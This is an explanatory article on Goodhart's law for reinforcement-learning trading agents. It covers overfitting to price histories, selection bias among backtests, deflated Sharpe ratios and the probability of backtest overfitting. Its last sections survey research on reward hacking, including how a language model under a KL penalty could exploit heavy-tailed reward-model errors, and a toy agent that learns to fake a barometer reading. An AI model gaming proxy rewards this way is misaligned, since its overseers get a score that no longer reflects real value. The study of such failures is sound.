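# Goodhart's Law and Agents Trained on Realised Market Returns

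## Market returns as a training reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a number, the reward. In finance, the reward can be the realised return, which is the gain or loss on the agent's position some time after it buys or sells. The market supplies this number, so no human has to judge whether the agent did well. But the designers' true objective is usually future profit at an acceptable risk, earned by skill. The realised return is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for that objective, and over days or weeks it depends mostly on news that nobody could have foreseen.

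Goodhart's law, a term used by economists and computer scientists and named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is roughly the principle that a measure tends to lose its connection with the thing it measured once people start to optimise it. Market returns are an odd case because the number can be perfectly accurate. If a share rises 3%, the return is real, but that one return is not enough to determine how much of it came from the agent's skill.

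### One trader, step by step

Brini and Tantari (2021) built a simulated market small enough to show all the parts. One agent trades one asset. At each step it receives two numbers, the asset's latest return and the number of shares it already holds, and these make up the state. The action is the number of shares to buy or sell. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. The simulator then moves the price, and the agent receives its reward:

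reward = holding × price gain − (γ/2) × variance × holding² − (λ/2) × variance × (shares traded)²

The price gain is what the asset earned above the risk-free interest rate. The second term is a penalty for risk and the third is a penalty for the cost of trading, and γ and λ set how steep these penalties are. Because the risk penalty uses the square of the position, doubling the position doubles its expected profit but quadruples the risk penalty, so the best position has a finite size.

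Training repeats this loop many thousands of times, adjusting the policy along the way. Brini and Tantari tested several algorithms, including the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the total later reward for each action in each state. It picks the action with the highest estimate, and after every step it moves that estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than usual.

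An action is "better than usual" if it has a positive advantage, which is the total reward expected after taking it minus the average expected over all the actions the policy might have taken in that state. If the average is a gain of $40 and buying 100 shares has an expected gain of $55, the purchase has an advantage of $15, and training makes it more likely. An action with an expected gain of $30 has an advantage of −$10, so training makes it less likely even though it makes money on average. In practice the agent observes only single outcomes, which include luck, so a purchase that happens to bring in $90 enters the calculation as an advantage of $50.

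Brini and Tantari simulated prices with a predictable component, so they knew the best possible strategy. On newly simulated prices, their DQN agents came close to that strategy's profit after about half of a 300,000-step training run. They count 252 steps to a year, so half a run is nearly 600 years of daily trading. Unlike a simulator, a stock exchange cannot supply that much experience, and they suggest training on synthetic prices first and then on real ones.

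### From a return to a reward

"Train it on returns" doesn't specify the time period, the benchmark or whether to subtract trading costs. Suppose an agent buys a share that falls 1% the next day and is 3% above the purchase price after ten days. The stock index rises 4% over the same ten days, and buying and selling cost 0.2% of the position.

| Definition of the reward | Reward for this trade |
| --- | --- |
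| Return after one day | −1.0% |
| Return after ten days | +3.0% |
| Return after ten days minus the index | −1.0% |
| The same, after costs | −1.2% |

All four figures are correct, but they reward different behaviour. A longer horizon gives a slow idea time to work but also lets more unrelated news affect the return. Subtracting a benchmark such as the index gives the excess return, which avoids rewarding the agent for a rising market but does reward a position that loses less than the index. If the designers leave out costs, the reward doesn't penalise frequent trading, and if they leave out risk, an agent with a real edge does best by taking the largest position it can. A common correction for risk is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually stated per year.

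*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, traces risk-adjusted rewards to work by Moody and Saffell in 2001. It also describes how a carelessly built simulator produces profits that no trader could have made, for example by letting the agent trade at a price not yet available, or by rescaling rewards with statistics that include future data. Because results in this field are so sensitive to the set-up, *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers state their cost model, reward definition and the dates that separate training from testing.

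### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers have extended the law to several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an inexact measure. If the score equals the goal plus noise, selecting high scores also selects high noise. A fund that keeps the traders with last year's best returns keeps some who were lucky, and the group does less well the next year. If luck and skill vary equally from trader to trader, half of the winners' lead over the average came from luck. Picking the winners is still better than picking at random, because their expected skill is also above average. *On Goodhart's law, with an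 application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether harder selection eventually becomes useless or harmful depends on how often the error takes extreme values.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's Law, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an agent learns on small orders that buying more earns more, and keeps increasing its orders until they are large enough to move the price against it.

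Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure but not the goal. For example, an agent rewarded on closing prices can buy a thinly traded share just before the close, which raises the recorded value of its holding but not the amount it could get by selling.

In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own aims. For example, a software vendor might know that a fund chooses trading programs by their profit in a backtest (a simulation on past prices) and tune its product to the years the fund will test.

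### A dog, a barometer and a button

Ashton, in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a toy problem to test whether an algorithm with enough practice would learn on its own to avoid the causal variant of Goodhart's Law. In the problem, a dog wants a walk. Air pressure is high or low with equal probability. High pressure brings sun nine times in ten, and low pressure brings rain just as often. A barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten, but a button sets its reading to high. The dog earns 8 points for a sunny walk without a coat and 4 for a rainy walk with one. It loses 8 points for wearing the wrong clothing and 1 for each period it waits indoors.

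If the dog doesn't press the button, sun follows a high reading with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a walk without a coat is worth 5.12 points on average. If the dog presses it, a high reading carries no information about the weather, so the same walk is worth 0 points on average.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the true pressure hidden. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05 points. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading that it had not caused, and averaged 4.15. Pressing the button was worse than ignoring it. By the probabilities above, a dog that dressed according to its first reading would average about 3.5 points. In a second experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, DQN averaged 0.87 points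 and A2C averaged 3.58.

Ashton hypothesises that the two algorithms' results differed because they learn from different experience. DQN is off-policy, so it can learn about one way of behaving from data gathered under another. It stores past steps, and in this experiment each stored step recorded the barometer reading but not whether the dog had just pressed the button. Natural and forced high readings therefore looked the same, and the good walks that followed natural ones raised the estimated value of forced ones. A2C is on-policy and learns only from its current behaviour, so once it begins to press the button, its data soon includes the disappointing walks that follow. Ashton adds that including earlier actions in the state might fix DQN's problem, and that A2C's success might be an artefact of this one environment.

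If a trading agent's state includes the latest price but not its own recent orders, the agent may be unable to tell a price rise caused by its own buying from one caused by outside news.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Luck would matter little if an agent could try each decision often enough. Suppose an action has some true average reward, and every trial adds an error that is zero on average. A policy-gradient update multiplies each reward by a factor that points towards making the action more likely, then averages over trials. If each trial's error is new and independent of the action, the errors' contribution to that average shrinks towards zero. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, that such noise leaves the update correct on average and adds variance that falls as the number of trials grows.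 The noise therefore slows learning but does not change which policy is best. They also prove that a systematic error, one that favours some actions over others, stays in the update however many trials the agent averages.

Reusing a price history turns luck into that kind of systematic error, called fixed noise. Suppose a share fell 6% in the ten days after 3 March because of a factory fire that nobody could have predicted. In the recorded data, betting against the share on 3 March earns 6% on every pass through the history. More passes reinforce the wrong lesson, and a network with enough capacity to recognise the price pattern of early March can memorise the answer.

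Overfitting, or fitting the accidents of the training data, is less of a problem in games and robot simulators, because different actions there lead to different later observations. In a replay of past prices, the prices are the same whatever the agent does. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) gives this as the reason trading agents are so prone to overfitting.

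Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately got agents to learn random rewards. They used cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible states into three regions and gave each region a set probability of having its reward multiplied by a random number between −1 and 1. Each starting position had its own fixed multipliers. Agents that always trained from one starting position learned the random reward. Agents trained from 100 starting positions could not memorise all the multipliers and learned the real task instead, unless every region was randomised and no true signal remained.

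Training on a single price history is much more like training from one starting position than from a hundred. Even a hundred starting positions will not always prevent memorisation. In a separate task, in which an agent uncovers parts of an image and then classifies it, Zhang and her colleagues found that a larger network memorised random labels for all 10,000 training images.

Memorising takes no neural network at all. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, generated 800 days of prices as a random walk, on which no trading rule has a positive expected profit. They then tried every setting of a simple rule with four parameters on the first 400 days. The best setting had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.62 there and −1.02 on the remaining 400 days. On 2,000 newly generated price paths its average was close to zero. (People who pick the best of many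 backtests run into the same trouble.)

Optimising a reward that contains a fixed error does not always do harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew a true reward at random for each of many small artificial environments, blended it with a second random reward, and optimised the blend with increasing pressure. The blend has the same form as a true signal with fixed noise added. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. They did not calibrate the blends to any market, so the percentage does not carry over to trading, though the same rise and fall can occur there.

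The obvious remedy is to vary the price history. The agents in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* train for ten episodes on real prices, then in rounds of ten episodes on resampled prices. For each round, the researchers build a new series by joining randomly chosen blocks of the real history. The agents go back to real prices only when the next phase of training begins. The order of events changes from round to round, but each block keeps its original returns, so an agent can still memorise any pattern shorter than a block.

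*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) trains across many assets, treating each as a separate source of experience. This adds less information when the assets move together. If 100 shares have an average correlation of 0.3, the result of a bet on all of them rising provides about as much information as the result of a bet on three unrelated shares (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3). *AlphaZeroBeta* uses market-neutral portfolios, whose offsetting long and short positions remove much of the shared movement.

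### How long skill takes to show

Even without memorising anything, an agent needs a great many returns before skill stands out from luck. Statisticians measure this with the t-statistic, the average return divided by the uncertainty of that average. By convention a value of 2 counts as evidence, since luck alone produces a value beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty. The noise in a yearly Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years, a relation that Sun and Lyuu cite from earlier work on how long a backtest should be. So the expected t-statistic is roughly the true Sharpe ratio times the square root of the years. For a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5:

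0.5 × √years = 2, which gives 16 years.

Because 2 is only the expected value after 16 years, about half of all agents with this much skill would still fall short of it.

Over short windows, an agent's returns are mostly noise. An agent with an expected return 10 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate and a standard deviation of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Expected return grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so over 10 of the year's 252 trading days the agent's expected gain above the risk-free rate is about 0.4% and its standard deviation is about 4%. If returns are normally distributed, this agent does worse than the risk-free rate in 46% of ten-day windows, compared with 50% for an agent with no skill.

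An agent that decides every day seems to gather evidence faster, since it collects about 250 rewards a year. But if each reward is a ten-day return, Monday's and Tuesday's rewards have nine of their ten days in common. For an agent that stays on one side of the market, the correlation between neighbouring rewards is 0.9, then 0.8 for rewards two days apart, and so on down to zero. The overlap multiplies the variance of the average by

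1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 10,

and the 250 rewards hold about as much information as 25 separate windows. A designer who counts them as 250 independent results would expect a t-statistic of about 1.6 after one year with this agent. The correct figure is 0.5.

### What delay adds

If an edge builds up evenly over time, the length of the reward window doesn't change how much market history the agent needs to detect it. Longer windows have a better ratio of signal to noise, but there are fewer of them, and the two effects cancel. Real forecasts are seldom so even. Suppose the agent correctly reads a piece of news that moves the price only on the first day. A ten-day reward then has the same expected gain as a one-day reward but about 3.2 times (√10) the noise, so the agent needs ten times as many independent outcomes to learn the same thing.

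Delay also makes it harder to tell which decision earned the money. By the time a ten-day return arrives, a daily trader has made nine further decisions. If the reward is the change in the value of the whole account, it combines the results of all these decisions, and methods for dividing the credit among them have their own weaknesses. With a three-month horizon, the agent gets four separate outcomes a year, or 64 over the 16 years required in the earlier calculation.

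The market changes while an agent waits for its reward. An agent with a three-month reward learns in July whether its April decision suited the market in April. Using older data does not solve this. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023) studies agents that split a large order into small ones to keep the cost down. More training data alone did not stop these agents from overfitting, and the researchers warn that older data may come from a market that behaved differently.

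The usual compromise is a rolling window, which *AlphaZeroBeta* also uses. The agent trains on a fixed-length stretch of history, and the researchers tune its settings on a held-out part of that stretch, then test it out-of-sample on the period that follows. The window then moves forward and the oldest data drop out. This keeps the data relevant but limits the sample size. Over a five-year window, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of about 1.1.

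## Choosing the best of many backtested agents

Before training an agent, its designers choose settings such as the size of the neural network and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so designers usually train an agent with each of many combinations and keep the one with the best backtest. This selection also optimises realised returns, and it can favour a lucky agent even if none of the agents has memorised anything.

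Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, tried to detect this in agents that traded cryptocurrencies. They estimated how unreliable each selection was, rejected the least reliable, and compared the results on a later period in which the market crashed twice. Their test comes from earlier work on trading strategies in general, and the need for it is easiest to see with strategies that have no skill.

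### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher backtests 100 worthless strategies on one year of data each. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but the measured ones vary with a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of them is roughly the largest of 100 random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected maximum of N independent draws:

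E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. For N = 100:

0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.53

The best of the hundred agents will therefore have a backtested Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. Over one year, that equals a t-statistic of 2.5, which would pass the conventional test for a single strategy, but the agent's expected Sharpe ratio in the following year is zero. Rerunning the backtests doesn't help, because the luck comes from noise in the recorded prices, which are the same in every run.

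The expected maximum is 1.57 for ten strategies and only about 3.3 for a thousand, so most of the upward bias comes from the first few dozen trials.

Longer backtests reduce the problem, because the expected maximum, like the noise in each Sharpe ratio, shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Turning this around gives what Bailey and his colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

years = (E[max] / Sharpe ratio)²

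For 100 strategies and a Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum backtest length is 2.53², or 6.4 years. With only five years of data, 45 independent strategies are enough for the best one to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. The term "minimum backtest length" is a little misleading, since at exactly that length a researcher should still expect the best of several worthless strategies to score 1. The backtest has to be longer for the score to count as evidence.

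The formula assumes that the strategies are independent. A rule that compares the price with its 20-day average makes nearly the same trades as one that uses 21 days, so a hundred variants of one idea may amount to a few separate attempts. Bailey and his colleagues suggest estimating the effective number with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a data set. An outsider usually can't do this, because researchers rarely report how many strategies they tried.

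### How much of a winning score to believe

In practice some strategies in a group may be better than others, and the best score then reflects both skill and luck. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected true Sharpe ratio of any strategy in the group is:

group average + skill share × (measured Sharpe ratio − group average)

The skill share is the variance of the true Sharpe ratios divided by the variance of the measured ones, which includes variance due to luck. Using this share to adjust the measured ratios is called shrinkage, and it applies to the winner in the same way as to every other strategy.

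Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 100 independent strategies average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over one year of data, luck adds a variance of 1 to the measured ratios, so differences in skill account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2 of the total variance.

| Years of data | Skill share | Expected best measured Sharpe ratio | Expected true Sharpe ratio of that strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
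| 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A longer backtest lowers the top score but selects a better agent. Someone choosing between a winner that scored 2.8 over one year and a winner that scored 1.4 over sixteen years should prefer the second.

This rule removes the same fraction of every strategy's lead over the average. Sun and Lyuu describe work by Harvey and Liu, who concluded instead that a high Sharpe ratio generally needs a small reduction and a low one a large reduction. The right correction depends on the group of strategies. If nearly all of them are worthless and a few are excellent, a very high score in a long backtest probably belongs to one of the excellent ones, and halving it would be too large a correction.

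*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested how well backtests predicted later results for 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform where members of the public could write and backtest their own strategies. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the follow-up ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance, which is a correlation of at most about 0.14 in size. The correlation for annual returns was negative. LeCompte summarises the findings in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*.

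Besides overfitting, luck could help explain such a low figure, because eight months is a very short time in which to measure a Sharpe ratio. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the table, luck alone in the two periods would limit the explained share to about 8%. The actual figure is lower, so the algorithms differed less in skill than assumed, their developers had overfitted the backtests, or the market had changed.

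### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how much skill varies within the group. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a measure that instead compares the winner with what luck would produce. The measure also corrects for returns that are not normally distributed.

The researcher first works out a threshold, SR₀, by multiplying the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials by the expected maximum from the formula above. The second step measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, lies above the threshold compared with its own estimation error:

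DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, both Sharpe ratios are per period rather than per year, and Z(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Skewness is negative when the largest losses are bigger than the largest gains. Kurtosis rises with the frequency of extreme returns and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

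*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, uses the example of a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, or five years. It is the best of 100 trials whose yearly Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5, so the threshold is √0.5 × 2.53 ≈ 1.79. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.90, below the 0.95 that researchers commonly require. With normal returns it would be 0.94. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the threshold would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999.

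A value of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would score 0.90 or higher about 10% of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has a 90% chance of being skilled, because that chance also depends on how common skill is among the strategies that people try. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing these two probabilities among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios.

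The threshold can be too strict because it is calculated as if all the variation between trials were luck. If some strategies really are better than others, the differences in their skill also raise the threshold that the winner has to exceed.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

In a companion paper, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a test that makes no assumption about the distribution of returns. It measures how often the winner on one half of the record does badly on the other half. The researcher needs the returns of every strategy tried, including the failures, and proceeds as follows:

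1. Put the returns in a table with one row for each period and one column for each strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Take eight blocks and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank all the strategies on the other eight blocks and note whether that winner falls below the median.
5. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

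The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these combinations in which the winner later ranks below the median. If the strategies are equally worthless and their returns are random, the winner's later rank is random too, and the expected result is 50%. A much lower figure means choosing the winner works better than choosing at random. Bailey and his colleagues describe 5% as the customary limit for accepting a model.

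"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" tests its method for estimating that probability on a rule that takes a position on a fixed day of each month and holds it for a fixed number of days. On 1,000 days of random-walk prices, the best of 8,800 versions of the rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. On a second series, with a small upward drift added in the first five days of each month, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. The two ratios are close, but the estimated probability of overfitting was 55% for the first series and 13% for the second, which had a real pattern to find.

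The test also needs a long history to identify a good strategy. In one simulation, 99 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of zero and one had a Sharpe ratio of 1. The estimated probability of overfitting was 70–80% with 1,000 daily returns and 40–50% with 2,000. These figures are somewhat exaggerated because Bailey and his colleagues adjusted every series to have exactly its intended Sharpe ratio over the whole period. A worthless strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other.

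The test uses only ranks, so it evaluates the procedure for selecting a strategy and cannot show that any strategy has skill. If 50 agents in a falling market each keep a different fixed fraction of their money in cash, the one with the most cash ranks first on both halves of the record, however it is split. The probability of overfitting is then zero, although all 50 agents may lose money and none can predict anything. Conversely, if 50 agents are equally skilled, their ranks depend on luck and the probability is around 50%, even though any of them would be a good choice.

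A researcher can lower the result by adding strategies that are certain to fail, since the winner will then beat them on both halves of the data. Leaving out real failures also distorts the result. If the whole record comes from one set of market conditions, the test cannot detect a strategy that suits only those conditions.

Bailey and his colleagues warn that Goodhart's law also applies to the probability of overfitting if researchers use it as a search target. A researcher who keeps changing the strategies until the probability falls below 5% may find a set whose in-sample and out-of-sample ranks agree by chance.

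### Reinforcement-learning traders in a cryptocurrency crash

Gort and colleagues trained agents that could trade ten cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ether, every five minutes. Each time, an agent received 81 numbers describing its cash, its holdings, current prices and six market indicators for each coin. Its reward was the change in the value of its account after a 0.3% fee on each trade. It could not bet on falling prices, so its only protection against a general fall was to hold cash.

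The training data ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022 and the test data from 1 May to 27 June. The training period contains 25,055 price records per coin but lasts only 87 days. Over that period, the annualised Sharpe ratio of an agent with no skill has a standard deviation of about 2, and the best of 50 independent agents with no skill would score about 4.7. Agents that hold the same ten coins are far from independent, so their best score would be lower.

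The researchers varied six settings, which gave 2,700 possible combinations, and tried 50 of them for each method. If they drew the 50 at random, there was a 92% chance of including at least one from the best 5%.

They compared three ways of scoring a combination. The walk-forward method trains an agent on one stretch of the data and scores it on the next, so a combination can win because it suits that one stretch. In k-fold cross-validation, they divided the data into five blocks and held out each block in turn while training on the other four. Their preferred method, combinatorial cross-validation, holds out two of the five blocks at a time, which gives ten splits, and selects the combination with the best average score. With each method, they planned to train a new agent with the winning settings on the whole training period.

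Gort and colleagues used all three methods with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. They also used combinatorial cross-validation with TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that learn from stored experience. Then they used 14 blocks to estimate the probability of overfitting for each, and rejected any with an estimate of 10% or more.

| Method | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in the test period |
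| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, combinatorial (preferred) | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% |
| PPO, k-fold | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten coins | – | – | −47.8% |
| S&P cryptocurrency index | – | – | −50.8% |

The preferred method and k-fold gave practically the same estimate of the probability of overfitting, with the k-fold figure slightly lower. The preferred agent lost about 21 percentage points less in the test, but estimates this close can't account for that difference.

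Only the preferred PPO agent's results support Gort and colleagues' conclusion that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. The k-fold agent had the lowest probability of overfitting but lost more than the walk-forward agent, which they had rejected. The accepted TD3 agent lost almost exactly as much as the rejected SAC agent. Two of the three accepted agents did worse than buying equal amounts of every coin. The researchers would have rejected all five agents if they had used the customary 5% limit on the probability of overfitting.

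The estimates may not be comparable. In the original test, each row of the table is one moment in time. Gort and colleagues instead averaged each combination's returns across its validation sets, position by position, so with ten splits, each row mixes returns from several dates. Averaging removes some noise and probably makes the ranks more stable. The walk-forward method has only one validation set, so this noise isn't averaged out, which could explain part of its higher estimate.

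The preferred agent's smaller loss is also doubtful evidence of trading skill. Its returns were about half as volatile as the equal-weight portfolio's, as they would be if it had kept much of its money in cash. An investor who put half their money in the equal-weight portfolio and kept the rest in cash would have lost only 23.9%, with similar or lower volatility.

All the agents also had some help from hindsight. A safety rule made them sell everything when an index of cryptocurrency volatility rose above about 90. The researchers set that threshold by averaging the volatility index over the two crashes in the test period, so nobody trading at the start of May could have known it. The rule makes the comparison with the equal-weight portfolio and the benchmark index too favourable to the agents, but it doesn't explain the differences among the agents.

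Gort and colleagues named PPO the best agent after seeing the test returns. Its 35% loss is therefore the best of five results on the same 58 days. A fair estimate of how it would perform requires another period that was not used to choose it.

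## Extreme errors and limits on optimisation

The formula for the best result among many worthless strategies assumes that luck follows a normal distribution. Extreme market returns are much more common than they would be under that distribution, so one lucky trade can outweigh years of ordinary ones. A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to keep the trained policy close to the one it started from, in the hope that a policy similar to a sensible one won't perform very badly. How well this works depends on how often the error in the reward is extreme.

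### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise its tail is light. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a value ten standard deviations above its mean is too rare ever to observe.

The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 3, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation about 0.87, yet one draw in a thousand exceeds 10 and one in a billion exceeds 1,000. Draws above any threshold average 1.5 times that threshold.

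### The price of an extreme reward

Designers usually measure the distance between a trained policy and its reference policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all outputs of P × ln(P/Q)

P is the trained policy's probability of an output and Q is the reference policy's. The divergence is in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. This penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings.

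In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what the KL penalty can guarantee. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error, and assume that actions have deterministic effects and that the reward depends only on the final state. A language model meets these assumptions because it adds one piece of text at a time and is scored on the finished answer. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with such a small KL divergence can barely increase it, so nearly all the gain in proxy reward is error.

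Suppose the errors follow the Pareto distribution above, and the trained policy moves 1% of its probability onto outputs with errors above 1,000. Those outputs have an average error of 1,500, so the mean reward rises by about 15. The reference policy produces them one time in a billion, so the KL cost is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats.

A policy can get the same reward with a smaller KL divergence by moving less probability onto more extreme errors. The last column of the table shows the most a policy could gain at the same KL divergence if the errors were normal with the same standard deviation.

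| Probability moved | Onto errors above | Rise in mean reward | KL cost (nats) | Largest rise with normal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 15 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.06 |

The result is much better with light tails. Kwa and his colleagues prove that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

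The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence will more probably grow together, which may allow true value to grow as well. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because this limits true value but not the error.

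### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and his colleagues also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random text included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

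Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for text with the highest possible reward. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model had a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ of writing it. Using this text for 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and increase the KL divergence from the original model by about 13 nats. They could not search every possible text, so this result doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

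A KL penalty can therefore help with such models. In one experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 for a small language model. The proxy reward fell, but another model acting as judge preferred the answers more often.

### When better options score lower

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study selection instead of training. They keep the options with the highest scores and ask whether a higher score still indicates a better option within that group. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it and follows a power law, such as the Pareto distribution, the correlation between score and goal within the group becomes negative.

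With the same Pareto errors and a minimum score of 100, an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, and those that pass score 150 on average. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 99, and those that pass average 1 + 148.5 = 149.5. Among the options that pass, the better ones therefore have the lower average score. Options with a goal of 1 are only about 3% more likely to pass than those with a goal of 0, so this selection is barely better than choosing at random.

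Even moderate selection can cause problems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide, that the share of options selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, that minimum is 14%. When the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the top options. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation again turns negative, but in their simulation this happens only among roughly the top one in four million.

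Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. This is doubtful in trading, because a reckless strategy has a wider range of outcomes than a careful one. Kwa and his colleagues give an example in which the errors are normal but occur only for options with a middling true value, between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go to middling options. They state that the average true value of the selected options approaches 0. It should approach 1, because the better middling options need a smaller error to reach a high score, but either way the average stops rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. Their error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options, so harder selection makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit.

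An error with a lighter tail isn't always safer. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and analyse an example where large errors tend to occur with small values of the goal. In that example, selection drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

### From the theorems to a market

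A live trader can't exploit heavy tails in the way Kwa and colleagues describe. Their harmful policy makes particular outputs with extreme rewards more likely, but a trader can't pick out the share that will rise 40% tomorrow. When the noise in returns is new each time, training can only favour actions with a better average return, and those averages vary much less than single returns.

When training replays a fixed history, each extreme return belongs to a known date, and an agent that recognises the date can choose the outcome. This argument extends the theorems to trading and is not part of them. A finite history cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because it has a largest return. Even so, a small calculation shows that a KL penalty may give little protection against memorising that return.

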